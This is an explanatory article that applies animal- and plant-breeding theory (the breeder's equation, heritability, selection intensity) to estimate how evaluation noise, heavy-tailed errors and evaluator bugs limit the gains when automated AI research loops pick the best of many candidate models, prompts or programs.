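# How evaluation noise limits the gains when AI systems select among models and experiments

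## Choosing among candidates, and the terms borrowed from breeding

Much automated AI research works by trial and selection. An AI system proposes many candidates, which may be models, prompts, programs or whole experiments. A computer scores each candidate on a test, and the best scorer becomes the starting point for the next round. The gain depends on how good the proposals are and how well the scores separate good candidates from bad ones. Scores are noisy, so the best scorer often owes part of its lead to luck, and the test may be only a proxy for the real goal. Animal and plant breeders have long faced the same problem, because a cow's milk record or a test plot's yield is also a noisy sign of what the breeder wants. Breeding theory predicts the gain from a round of selection, and researchers have begun to apply it to AI.

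### The loop

*Insights from Autoresearch for Solar Panel Segmentation* (Lekavičius, Kömürcü and colleagues, 2026) provides a simple example of the process. A language model tries to improve a program that trains a neural network to outline solar panels in images taken from above. In each round, the language model reads the current training program, the results of the last run and a short instruction file, then proposes an edit, such as a different learning-rate schedule. The edited program trains a network for one hour on a single GPU. An evaluator, which the language model cannot alter, then scores the network on 256 validation images. The score is intersection over union, which is the area where predicted and real panels overlap divided by the total area covered by either, so a perfect outline scores 1. The system keeps the edit if the new score is higher than the current program's score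 and discards it otherwise.

One of the three campaigns raised its score from 0.723 to 0.858 within 24 experiments, keeping nine edits. One edit, which added a term rewarding overlap to the training objective, accounted for 0.103 of that gain. Another, which flipped training images vertically, added 0.0001. The team ran every edit with one random seed, so they did not measure how much the score varies between training runs of the same program. They acknowledge that the later gains, on the order of 0.001, are within that variation, so it is unclear whether vertical flipping helped. The final program scored 0.836 on 256 fresh test images. The drop of 0.022 could reflect luck in selecting edits, or the test images could be harder. The team did not test the starting program on these images, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

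In this case, the *incumbent* is the program currently kept, which every new edit must beat. The validation images are the *selection set*, the items used to choose which candidate to keep. The test images are a *held-out set*. Nobody uses them to choose, so they can give an unbiased estimate of how good the chosen candidate is.

The solar-panel team took its method from *autoresearch* (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In *autoresearch*, an agent edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps or discards the change, completing about 100 experiments a night. Bigger research agents work on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, where training and evaluating one candidate can take hours. *AIRA_2* (2026), which describes one such agent, lists overfitting to a reused validation set and random variation in execution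 among the obstacles these agents face.

Prompt optimizers change the text a model receives without changing the model. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) most closely studies a version in which a model reads its current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher on the selection set, which had as few as 16 questions. Similar systems revise an agent's memory, its tools or the code around it.

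In program search, the candidates are the programs people want, such as a rule for solving scheduling problems. The method keeps a population of programs, and a language model writes new ones based on the better ones and their scores. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also lets an agent run its own experiments on a candidate between official evaluations. It reached the final quality of rival systems with far fewer evaluations. A single score can require sixteen short answers or hours of training, but the next step is always to rank the candidates by score and keep the top ones.

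### What a score contains

A candidate's *true value* is its average performance over unlimited fresh evaluation on the goal that matters. Nobody ever observes it, so the loop relies on a *score*, which equals the true value plus an error. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) bases its analysis of self-improving agents on a split of this kind, with an error that averages to zero over many evaluations. Its agents take a different path each time they attempt a task, so the same prompt can pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Random seeds have a similar effect on training runs, and a short test may happen to contain questions that suit one candidate.

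*Evaluation noise* is the part of a score that would change if the same candidate were evaluated again. Averaging repeated evaluations reduces this noise, but it doesn't fix a mismatch between the test and the goal. For example, a grader that accepts only one answer format rewards any prompt that asks for that format. Breeders have separate terms for these two problems, which are easiest to explain with a dairy herd.

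### The breeders' terms

Suppose a herd of 1,000 cows averages 8,000 kg of milk per cow per year, with a standard deviation of 1,000 kg. A cow's record depends on her genes, but also on her feed, the weather and any illness that year. *Heritability*, written h², is the share of the variance in records that comes from genetic differences. Suppose it is 0.3 here. *Accuracy*, written r, is the correlation between a cow's record and her genetic merit for the breeder's goal. When the record measures that goal directly, accuracy is the square root of heritability, here about 0.55. Accuracy is lower when the record measures a stand-in for the goal. How much lower depends on the *proxy correlation*, which is the correlation between true performance on the test and true performance on the real goal.

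The farmer now breeds only from the 50 best milkers. In a bell-shaped distribution, the top 5% lie on average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, according to Walsh and Lynch's textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean*. That figure is the *selection intensity*, i. The same distance in kilograms, 2,060 kg, is the *selection differential*, S. In a herd half as variable, the same intensity would give a differential of only 1,030 kg. Breeding from the top 25% instead of the top 5% would lower the intensity to 1.27.

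The breeder's equation, R = h²S, gives the response R, the part of the differential S that selection gains. It follows from an ordinary regression of merit on records. The chosen cows gave 2,060 kg more milk than the herd average. Their genes account, on average, for 0.3 × 2,060 = 618 kg of that, and good feed and luck account for the rest.

Breeders can raise accuracy without changing the animals. A bull gives no milk, so they judge him by his daughters, and *Genetics of animal health and disease in cattle* describes how accuracy rises as more daughters have records. Crop breeders raise it by improving field trials or sowing each variety in more plots. An AI loop can do the same by using a longer test or running each candidate several times.

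The heritability of a trait, or of a benchmark score, depends on which candidates are compared and how they are tested. Iowa State University's *Selection Response* (2021), a text for plant breeders, warns against quoting heritability without stating the population of genotypes, the target environments, the unit on which selection acts and the unit in which the response appears. For an AI loop, that means stating which pool of candidates, which tasks, how many runs go into one score, and what people will finally use. The solar-panel campaign shows why the pool matters. One early proposal was an edit that raised overlap by a tenth of a point, which one training run could easily reveal. Later proposals differed by thousandths, so a one-run score gave almost no information about which was better. Heritability had very probably fallen sharply because the candidates were closer together, even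 though the evaluator was the same.

### Where the theory comes from

Most accounts trace the equation to Jay Lush, who taught animal breeding at Iowa State from 1930 to 1966, but Walsh and Lynch call its origin somewhat unclear and find elements of it in 1903 work by the statistician Karl Pearson. Lush's former student Ollivier notes in *Jay Lush*, a memoir published in Lohmann Information, that the equation does not appear in the 1937 edition of Lush's textbook, *Animal Breeding Plans*. Lush set it out in the third edition, of 1945, where he explained that a population improves by only a fraction of the selection differential and named that fraction heritability. He never used the phrase "breeder's equation", which Ollivier first came across decades later in the second volume of Lynch and Walsh's treatise.

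Later textbooks usually put time into the formula. Cobb, Juma and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the rate of genetic gain in public-sector plant breeding programs*, give the version that crop breeders now use:

gain per year = i × r × σ ÷ L

Here σ is the standard deviation of genetic merit and L is the *cycle time*, the years that one round of crossing, testing and selecting takes. Cobb and colleagues credit the plant breeder Eberhart with adding L, but livestock breeders had the idea earlier. In 1944 Dickerson and Hazel were already weighing intensity and accuracy against the length of a generation, and in his 1945 text Lush extended an example about fleece weight to predict a flock's yearly improvement. Cobb and colleagues see the formula mainly as a practical tool that breeders can use to ask which of the four terms a new technology changes, and by how much for the money. Anyone running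 an AI loop can ask the same thing about a faster GPU or a bigger test.

The theory entered computing through genetic algorithms, programs that keep a population of possible solutions, recombine and mutate the better ones, and repeat. Their inventors modeled them on natural selection, but Mühlenbein and Schlierkamp-Voosen (1993), in *The Science of Breeding and Its Application to the Breeder Genetic Algorithm*, modeled theirs on the human breeder. Their algorithm keeps a fixed top fraction of the population and mates the survivors at random, and they used the breeder's equation and heritability to predict how fast it would improve. A computer can score many of the problems people give to genetic algorithms exactly, whereas scores for language models are nearly always noisy. Hu and Tang's 2026 study uses the equation for something close to its original purpose, estimating how much of a winner's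 lead is real.

### How far the analogy goes

Ranking candidates on noisy measurements follows the same statistics in breeding and in AI, whether the measurement is kilograms of milk or questions answered, provided the assumptions about the distributions hold. Hu and Tang checked this on models that rewrote their own instructions. In nine settings, they measured how much of the winner's lead over its rivals on the selection questions remained on other questions. The breeders' formula, with bell-shaped distributions, missed the observed share by 0.064 on average. It tended to overestimate the share where a few rewrites were extremely bad, because those few inflate the apparent spread of merit without making it easier to choose among the rest.

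The term "inheritance" carries over less directly from breeding to AI. A cow passes on half her genes. *How Population Structure Impacts Genomic Selection Accuracy in Cross-Validation* models an offspring's merit as half the father's plus half the mother's, plus a random term for which genes each parent passed on. If the 50 chosen cows all mate with average bulls, their daughters gain about 309 kg, half of the 618 kg. An AI loop copies the whole prompt or program, so there is no halving or random draw.

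This also changes which kind of heritability applies. The usual breeder's equation uses *narrow-sense* heritability, which counts only the effects that genes have separately and pass on reliably. *Broad-sense* heritability also counts effects that depend on a particular combination of genes, which sexual reproduction breaks up but copying preserves. An AI artifact is therefore more like an inbred rice variety, whose seed grows into nearly the same plant, than like a dairy cow, and broad-sense heritability is the right kind for judging what the loop gains by keeping the artifact.

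The effect of a change can depend heavily on what it is combined with. In the solar-panel study, limiting the size of gradient steps improved the score by 0.002 in one campaign and cut it by 0.359 in another, which ran on different hardware with a different configuration. So a copy of the winner keeps everything that made it good, but an edited version may not, and whether better parents give better offspring has to be measured in each loop. AI systems can also pass on what they have learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares this to Lamarckian evolution, the inheritance of characteristics acquired during life, which cattle breeders cannot use.

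### A running example

To illustrate these quantities in AI, suppose the true values of a pool of candidates have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point on some benchmark. The loop scores each candidate once, with a noise standard deviation of 3 points. The benchmark measures the goal directly, and both true values and noise follow bell curves.

| | Dairy herd | Running example |
|---|---|---|
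| Standard deviation of true values | 548 kg | 1 point |
| Standard deviation of the error | 837 kg | 3 points |
| Standard deviation of scores | 1,000 kg | 3.16 points |
| Heritability (h²) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy (r) | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Selection intensity (i), keeping the top 5% | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| Selection differential (S), keeping the top 5% | 2,060 kg | 6.5 points |

The variance of the scores is the sum of the variance from real differences, which is 1, and the variance from noise, which is 9. The scores therefore have a standard deviation of 3.16 points, the square root of 10, and only a tenth of their variance reflects real differences.

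Noise of 3 points is realistic. Zeng and colleagues repeatedly re-evaluated the products of seven self-improvement methods and found noise standard deviations from 1.0 to 3.7 points on three benchmarks, and up to 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line tasks. The true spread of 1 point is a round number chosen for convenience, and the spread in real pools can be wider or narrower.

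With these figures, if the loop draws two candidates at random and keeps the higher scorer, it keeps the better one about 60% of the time. Some real cases are worse. When Zeng and colleagues compared pairs of written skills for Terminal-Bench agents using one trial each, the higher scorer was the better skill 49.7% of the time.

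## Predicting the gain from one round of selection

With two candidates from the running example, picking the higher scorer finds the better one about 60% of the time. Most loops choose among more than two, and the breeder's equation predicts how many points that choice gains on average. The prediction depends on how far the winner scores above the rest, how closely scores track true values, and how much the candidates' true values differ.

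### From a score to an expected true value

Suppose a candidate scores 5 points above its pool's average. Part of that lead is probably luck, and regression estimates how much of it reflects true value. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* derives the breeder's equation by regressing an animal's breeding value (the merit it passes on) on its measured trait. The same derivation applies to an AI loop, with a candidate's true value regressed on its score.

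The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the two quantities divided by the variance of the predictor, which here is the score. If the errors in the scores are unrelated to true values, the covariance of true value and score is simply the variance of the true values. So:

slope = variance of true values ÷ variance of scores = h²

In the running example the slope is 1 ÷ 10, or 0.1, so a candidate that scores 5 points above average has an expected true value 0.5 points above average. Likewise, if a group chosen by score has a mean score S points above the pool's mean, its true values are on average h²S points above the pool's mean. This is the breeder's equation, R = h²S.

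The differential S is the selection intensity i times the standard deviation of the scores, σ_score. Heritability is σ² ÷ σ_score², where σ is the standard deviation of true values, and one σ_score cancels:

gain = (σ² ÷ σ_score²) × i × σ_score = i × (σ ÷ σ_score) × σ = i × r × σ

The ratio σ ÷ σ_score is the accuracy r. The formula keeps its form when the test is only a proxy for the goal.

This gain is measured from the pool's average, which may be below the incumbent. When Hu and Tang had models rewrite their own instructions, the average rewrite after the first round lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points, depending on the setting. Suppose the pool in the running example averages 1 point below the incumbent. The winner among 100 candidates gains 0.79 points over the pool's average (see the next table), so a loop that always adopts the winner would end up about 0.2 points below the incumbent.

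### The best of N candidates

Most loops keep a single winner. The selection intensity is then the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral for any rank, and for the maximum it reduces to

i = N ∫ x Φ(x)^(N−1) φ(x) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of x. Any of the N candidates could win, scoring x with density φ(x), while the other N − 1 all score below x with probability Φ(x)^(N−1). The integral has no simple general solution, but a computer can evaluate it easily. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives the approximation (0.2069 × ln(ln N) + 0.942)⁴ for N from 2 to 100 million, which is within about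 0.01 of every intensity below.

| Candidates (N) | Selection intensity (i) | √(2 ln N) | Gain in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 | 0.18 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.67 | 0.33 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 0.49 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 0.79 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 1.03 points |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 1.22 points |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 | 1.54 points |

The third column is a common approximation that describes how the maximum grows when N is very large. It is poor for the number of candidates most loops use. It is 39% too high for 10 candidates, 21% too high for 100 and still 8% too high for a million.

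When a loop keeps several candidates, the intensity is the average of the top few instead. In a very large pool, it is 0.80 for the top half, 1.27 for the top quarter, 1.75 for the top tenth and 2.67 for the top hundredth. The values are slightly lower in small pools. The best five of 20, for example, average 1.21 rather than 1.27.

The last column multiplies the intensity by r = 0.316 and σ = 1. For the best of 100, the winner's score is on average 2.51 × 3.16 = 7.9 points above the pool's average, but its true value is on average only 0.79 points above. The other 7.1 points are luck, so the winning score is a poor estimate of the winner's true value. The winner's true value also varies around its average, and about one time in five it is below the pool's average.

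### Which term to improve

Writing out the accuracy shows how the formula responds to each change:

gain = i × σ² ÷ √(σ² + σ_e²)

Here σ_e is the standard deviation of the evaluation noise. The true spread σ appears twice because a wider spread makes the best candidates better and makes candidates easier to tell apart. When σ_e is much larger than σ, doubling σ nearly quadruples the gain.

| Change to the running example | Gain from one round |
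|---|---|
| None (best of 100, noise of 3 points, true spread of 1 point) | 0.79 points |
| Test 200 candidates | 0.87 points |
| Halve the noise to 1.5 points | 1.39 points |
| Double the true spread to 2 points | 2.78 points |

The changes differ in cost, so the table doesn't show which is the best value. Covarrubias-Pazaran, Martini and colleagues (2021), in *Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles*, advise crop breeders to calculate the cost of every step and simulate a change before making it. They also advise monitoring the variance in breeding populations, because selection can't produce gains without it.

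An AI loop can run out of variance among its candidates very quickly. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, asked two Claude models for small edits to a program that decides which bin each arriving item should go into. With one model, 599 of 600 fresh edits performed identically, and with the other, all 600 did. Generating more candidates or improving the test could not have produced a worthwhile gain from either pool. When Li asked for rewrites instead, the programs truly differed in performance, so there were better ones to select.

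Making up for lost accuracy takes far more candidates. If a loop keeps the best of 10 and its accuracy halves, it needs twice the selection intensity to gain as much, 3.08 instead of 1.54, which takes about 570 candidates. In the running example, selecting the best of 10 perfectly measured candidates would gain 1.54 points. Matching that gain with one noisy score per candidate takes about a million candidates.

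The approximation √(2 ln N) is off by only 10% to 40% in the earlier table, but its errors are much larger when it is used to solve for N. In the comparisons above, it would give 10,000 candidates instead of 570 for the first answer, and ten billion instead of a million for the second.

### In what sense noise caps the gain

When errors and true values are normally distributed, the loop achieves a fraction r of the gain that perfect measurement would give, however many candidates there are. In the running example, r is 32%. Li states as a proposition that the expected gain from choosing the best of N candidates grows without bound as N increases, approximately in proportion to √(2 ln N) when N is large.

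In practice, that growth is so slow that the gain seems capped. In the running example, going from 10,000 to a million candidates takes 990,000 more evaluations and adds 0.32 points. Growth was similarly slow in Li's simulations. With noise as large as the true spread, the best of 32 candidates gained 1.45 standard deviations and the best of 32,768 gained 2.92, so a thousandfold increase in candidates only doubled the gain. Noise reduces the gain at any number of candidates, but growth would still be slow with perfect measurement, because the slowness comes from the shape of the bell curve.

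With some other kinds of noise, the gain has a limit, however many candidates there are. Li also analyzes Gumbel noise, a skewed distribution whose upper tail shrinks exponentially, much more slowly than a bell curve's. When the true values are normally distributed, the gain approaches σ² ÷ b as the number of candidates grows, where b is the scale of the noise. In one simulation with σ and b both equal to 1, selecting the top scorer among 16,384 candidates gave a gain of 1.00, the predicted limit.

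Gumbel noise with the running example's standard deviation of 3 points has a scale of 2.34, so the ceiling on the gain is 0.43 points. That is little more than half the gain from selecting the best of 100 under normal noise. Heritability is 0.1 in both cases, so the gain from a large pool depends on the shape of the noise distribution far from its center as well as on heritability.

### Errors with heavy tails

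The shape of the noise distribution affects what a high score implies about a candidate. A candidate that scores 30 points above average might be average with an error of 30 points, or 1 point better than average with an error of 29. How strongly the score favors the second possibility depends on how many times likelier an error of 29 points is than an error of 30. The next table gives this ratio for three noise distributions, all with a standard deviation of 3 points. The tails of the Laplace distribution shrink exponentially as the error grows, while those of Student's t with 3 degrees of freedom shrink more slowly, as a power of the error's size.

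| Noise distribution | Error of 2 points compared with 3 | 11 compared with 12 | 29 compared with 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.3 times as likely | 3.6 times | 27 times |
| Laplace | 1.6 times | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.9 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

Under normal noise, the higher a candidate's score, the stronger the evidence that it is better. Under Laplace noise, the evidence stops getting stronger beyond some score. Under t-distributed noise, it eventually weakens, and an extreme score is evidence of almost nothing except an extreme error. The regression of true value on score then rises at first and falls back towards the pool's average, instead of following a straight line.

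Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a version of this result. They mainly study the training of language models on learned rewards, but one theorem applies to simple selection. Suppose a loop keeps every candidate whose score exceeds some threshold, and the errors are independent of the true values. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the true values, then the average true value of the kept candidates falls back to the pool's average as the threshold rises. Heavy-tailed means roughly that when two errors add up to a huge total, one of them almost certainly makes up nearly all of it. They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and the true values have no upper limit, the gain grows without bound as the threshold rises.

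*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) contains a similar result about correlations. As a measure is pushed to its extreme, its correlation with the goal weakens very slowly if the discrepancy between the two is normally distributed, but can turn negative if the discrepancy follows a power law.

A rising threshold isn't quite the same as taking the best of N, as Li points out. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to the best of N when true values have an upper and a lower limit. As N grows, the winner's expected true value approaches the maximum under normal errors, levels off below it under Laplace errors, and returns to the pool's average under power-law errors. In the last case, if selection helps at any N, some finite N is best, and testing more candidates makes the expected result worse.

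Gui and colleagues simulated pools of up to 512 candidates at six levels of correlation between score and true value. For t-distributed errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the gain peaked and then fell at every level, though a higher correlation delayed the peak and made the fall smaller. With 30 degrees of freedom, where the t distribution is close to a normal distribution, the gain was still rising at 512 candidates. The theory predicts that it would eventually fall there too, but only in pools far larger than those simulated.

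A rare bug can have the same effect as a heavy tail. Suppose that for one candidate in 1,000, the evaluator in the running example crashes and records a perfect score whatever the candidate's quality. If those candidates are average in true value, the expected gain becomes:

| Candidates (N) | Chance that at least one has a false perfect score | Gain without the bug | Gain with the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
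| 10 | 1% | 0.49 points | 0.48 points |
| 100 | 10% | 0.79 points | 0.72 points |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.03 points | 0.38 points |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 1.22 points | 0.00 points |

The gain peaks at around 130 candidates, so someone who tested the loop only with pools of up to 100 would have seen steady improvement. For this reason, Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest pool tested. A pool of N candidates mostly tests the top 1/N of the score distribution, so a defect confined to a smaller fraction of the distribution hardly shows.

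Evidence is mixed on how often real evaluations behave this way. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which are neural networks trained to score text as human raters would. One of them, Starling 7B, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama model, and its scores looked roughly normal. A search for high-scoring strings also found only modest rewards. On random strings of tokens, the tail of Starling's scores was harder to classify. These results are mildly reassuring because light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors. But earlier work found that optimizing hard against a reward model lowers quality. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, whereas their theorems on light-tailed errors assume the two are independent.

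For answers that are simply right or wrong, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyzes selection by comparing the highest-scoring right answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. Gui and colleagues looked for cases where the wrong answers score higher. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using public sets of 32 answers per question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average, and all six involved writing code. With the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked when the top-scoring answer was chosen from two and was 5.9 points lower when it was chosen from 32. With three other reward models, choosing the top-scoring answer was less accurate than choosing at random, by 8 to 17 points when there were 32 answers.

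These failures involve a learned judge's mistakes, which would mostly recur if the judge scored the same answer again, so they are less informative about evaluation noise itself. The error in an average over many pass-or-fail questions is close to normally distributed, at least near the center. Heavy tails seem more likely where one event can dominate a score, as when measuring running time or using an evaluator that occasionally crashes.

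### When the other assumptions fail

The formula also assumes that the regression of true values on scores is a straight line. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* notes that this is guaranteed when true values and scores are jointly normal. If the regression is curved, two groups with the same average score can have different average true values. Heywood (2005), in *An Exact Form of the Breeder's Equation*, argues that the ratio of variances should be treated as an approximation to the regression slope, rather than the reverse. A selection loop can apply this advice by scoring its candidates again on fresh questions and checking how much of their initial lead remains at different score levels.

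True values are often far from normally distributed. In Hu and Tang's study, rare instruction rewrites that performed very badly made the formula's predictions too high. When they replaced the normal distribution with the one they had observed, their average error in predicting the surviving share of the winner's lead fell from 0.064 to 0.034.

Rare successes can have the opposite effect, making the expected gain much larger than the breeder's equation predicts. Suppose each candidate in the running example has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a breakthrough, with a true improvement of 20 points. A pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one breakthrough, and a 20-point lead is easy to detect with 3 points of noise. The expected gain is about 13 points, but the equation predicts 1.4 even with the correct variances. Large pools can therefore be much more useful than the table of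 intensities suggests when a loop searches for rare, large improvements.

Correlated errors can be harmless. If every candidate answers the same unusually easy questions, all scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. Hu and Tang separate this shared error from the part that differs between candidates, and only the second part should count as noise when calculating the accuracy. In their runs, the second part made up 44% to 60% of the error variance in a candidate's measured gain over the incumbent. If half of the noise variance in the running example were shared, the accuracy would rise from 0.32 to 0.43, and selecting the best of 100 candidates would gain 1.07 points instead of 0.79. The shared part still matters when the loop compares the winner with an incumbent that was scored on different questions.

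Noise that varies between candidates is more harmful than equal noise, because the noisiest candidates are the most likely to get extreme scores. Gui and colleagues prove that if errors are normally distributed but their size depends on true value, the winner's expected true value approaches whatever value has the noisiest scores as the pool grows. If the worst candidates are the noisiest, choosing the top scorer from a large enough pool does worse than choosing at random. This happened in their simulations, even when the score ranked pairs of candidates correctly 83% of the time.

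Noise can cap the gain from selection even when the errors are unbiased. Kwa and colleagues describe a pool with normally distributed true values, in which candidates within one standard deviation of the average get noisy scores and all others get exact ones. A very high score then almost always belongs to a candidate near the average. They say the gain approaches zero as the score required for selection rises, but for the distributions they give, it approaches one standard deviation. If all the scores had been equally noisy, the gain would have grown without limit.

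Ordinary benchmarks have a mild form of this imbalance. On 100 pass-or-fail questions, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points for a candidate that gets half of them right and 3 points for one that gets 90% right. The effect is negligible among candidates whose accuracy differs by only a point or two. It is larger when a loop scores some candidates on fewer questions than others, because those tested on fewer questions will win too often.

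Errors can also depend on true value in a way that favors bad candidates. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyzes a case in which candidates with low true value tend to have the largest positive errors. Choosing the highest score in that case drives the selected candidate's true value to its minimum, which is worse than the average value that results when errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value.

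Finally, many scores can't exceed 100%. If true values approach that limit, the gain can't exceed the distance from the pool's average to the top, and it slows well before getting there. A limit on the measured scores can stop the gain much earlier. If candidates average 90% with a true spread of 1 point, and each answers 20 equally hard questions, about 12% of them will get all 20 right. A pool of 100 will then have about a dozen perfect scores, and the loop can only pick among them at random. The formula predicts a gain of 0.37 points for the best of 100 and 0.57 for the best of 10,000. The actual gain stops at 0.22 points, the average advantage of a candidate with a perfect score over the pool's average, and adding more candidates doesn't raise it.

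## Measuring how noisy an evaluation is

The formula for the gain depends on the spread of true values among the candidates and the size of the evaluation noise. A loop's logs contain only the spread of scores, which combines the two. Separating them usually requires deciding which kinds of variation count as noise, then scoring the same candidates more than once.

### Where the error comes from

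| Source of error | What varies | When repeated scoring reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items | Which questions the test happens to contain | Only with fresh questions |
| Sampling of outputs | What a model writes or does, given the same task | On any repeat |
| Training seed | The initial weights and the order of the training data | Only with retraining |
| Data split | Which examples go into training and which into the selection set | Only with a new split |
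| Harness faults | Timeouts, failed tools and overloaded services | On repeats, if the fault comes and goes |

Output sampling matters most for agents, because an early difference affects every later step. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested 12 combinations of model, surrounding software and sampling setting, running each ten times on the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation was 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the likeliest next token, didn't shrink the spread, because small numerical differences between runs remain. In one case, two temperature-zero runs matched for 93 tokens. Then one searched a single file and the other a whole directory, and only the second run fixed the bug.

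The harness is the software that runs a candidate and collects its results. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) stopped each question after 120 seconds and counted unfinished answers as wrong, which is a common rule. Under this rule, a slow server can lower a score. Time limits can have a large effect on scores. In one experiment by Zeng and colleagues, agents succeeded in 39.7% of attempts at Terminal-Bench tasks within the normal limits and 49.2% within two hours.

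Seed variation counts as noise when the loop keeps the training program, as *autoresearch* does, because the next run draws a new seed and loses any advantage from a lucky one. Measuring noise in such a loop requires retraining the model for each repeat. If the loop keeps the trained model instead, a lucky seed is a real advantage, because a copy of the model has the same weights.

### Separating noise from real differences

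The law of total variance splits the variance of scores into two parts:

variance of scores = average variance of repeated scores of one candidate + variance of true values between candidates

The first part is the evaluation noise, σ_e², and the second is σ². A standard procedure estimates both:

1. Draw R candidates at random from the pool. The top scorers alone would not do, because selection has already narrowed their spread.
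2. Score each one M times, redrawing everything that counts as noise.
3. Calculate the variance of each candidate's M scores. The average of these variances estimates σ_e².
4. Calculate the variance of the R candidates' average scores and subtract σ_e² ÷ M, the noise that remains in the averages. The result estimates σ².
5. Divide σ² by σ² + σ_e² to get h².

Suppose someone scores 20 candidates from the running example five times each. Each candidate's repeated scores have a variance of about 9, and the 20 averages have a variance of about 2.8. Noise accounts for 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 of the 2.8, which leaves 1 for real differences and gives a heritability of 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1. Without subtracting the noise, the estimate would be 0.24.

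These 100 evaluations estimate the noise well. Its standard deviation is 3 points, and the estimate has a standard error of about 0.24. They estimate the true spread poorly. The estimate of σ² has a standard error of 0.95, almost as large as σ² itself, and is negative about one time in seven. Scoring 50 candidates ten times each would reduce that standard error to about 0.4. Measuring heritability when it is low therefore takes hundreds of evaluations.

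Noise can be estimated more precisely from results on individual questions than from total scores. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, simulated five runs on 100 questions, each with an even chance of a right answer. One method estimated the noise from the variance of the five total scores. The other combined the variances calculated for each question, and its estimates had about 1/500 the variance of the first method's estimates. The second method assumes that errors on different questions are independent, which is reasonable for noise from output sampling but not for noise from training seeds, because one seed affects every answer.

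*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) came close to measuring h² directly. Its agents had to find and operate published scientific models, such as one that estimates galaxies' redshifts from images. The team varied the agents' instructions, reasoning, time limit and underlying language model, and ran each configuration five times. Differences between configurations explained 39.4% of the variance in scores, or 46.1% after the team excluded runs that didn't beat a trivial answer by a set margin. These figures cover only finished runs, but a real loop would also have to score unfinished ones. In this study, 42% of configurations finished on some attempts but not others.

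Averaging k independent scores divides the noise variance by k, so heritability rises to

h² of the average = k × h² ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × h²)

With five runs, the heritability in Wiedmann and colleagues' study rises from 0.39 to 0.76. The running example would need about 30 runs to reach the same level. Wiedmann and colleagues' configurations ranged from no guidance to a full recipe for the task, so heritability would probably be much lower among small edits to one program.

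A loop can also get a rough estimate of the noise without repeating any evaluations. Hu and Tang compared rival candidates that had answered the same questions. They took the variance, across questions, of the difference between two candidates' results and divided it by twice the number of questions. This estimates the noise variance that affects the ranking. Subtracting it from the variance of the candidates' scores estimates the variance due to real differences. Applied to a loop's own history, this method predicted the share of the winner's lead that survived with an average error of 0.10. With only 16 questions, the estimates from single runs had a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21, which is large for a quantity between 0 and 1.

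### Why candidates should answer the same questions

Repeating a fixed test can make it look more reliable than it is. Suppose a candidate always solves the same 50 of 100 questions and fails the rest. Every repeat gives 50%, but 100 fresh questions from the same source would typically give a score about 5 points higher or lower. If the candidate instead has an even chance of solving each question, scores on the same 100 questions also typically vary by about 5 points, so repeats show all of the noise. Wang's decomposition separates these two kinds of noise, one from the choice of questions and one from the sampling of answers.

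In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, three runs of one model with different random seeds had standard deviations below half a point on every task measured. The paper warns against using these figures to compare models, because the choice of items is a larger source of uncertainty. The reruns by Bjarnason and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues also kept the tasks fixed, so their noise figures leave out the uncertainty from choosing items.

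When two candidates answer the same questions, much of the error from the choice of questions cancels. The variance of the difference between candidates A and B is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 × Cov(A, B)

The covariance is large when the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. Suppose model A gets 60 of 100 questions right and model B gets 63. If they answered different sets of 100 questions, the difference of 3 points has a standard error of 6.9 points. If they answered the same 100 questions and their results differ on only five, the standard error is 2.2 points. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong don't affect the ranking.

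Even so, small tests remain very noisy. In Hu and Tang's runs, the error in a rewrite's measured gain over the incumbent had a standard deviation of roughly 4 to 11 points when tested on 16 questions and 1 to 3 points when tested on 256.

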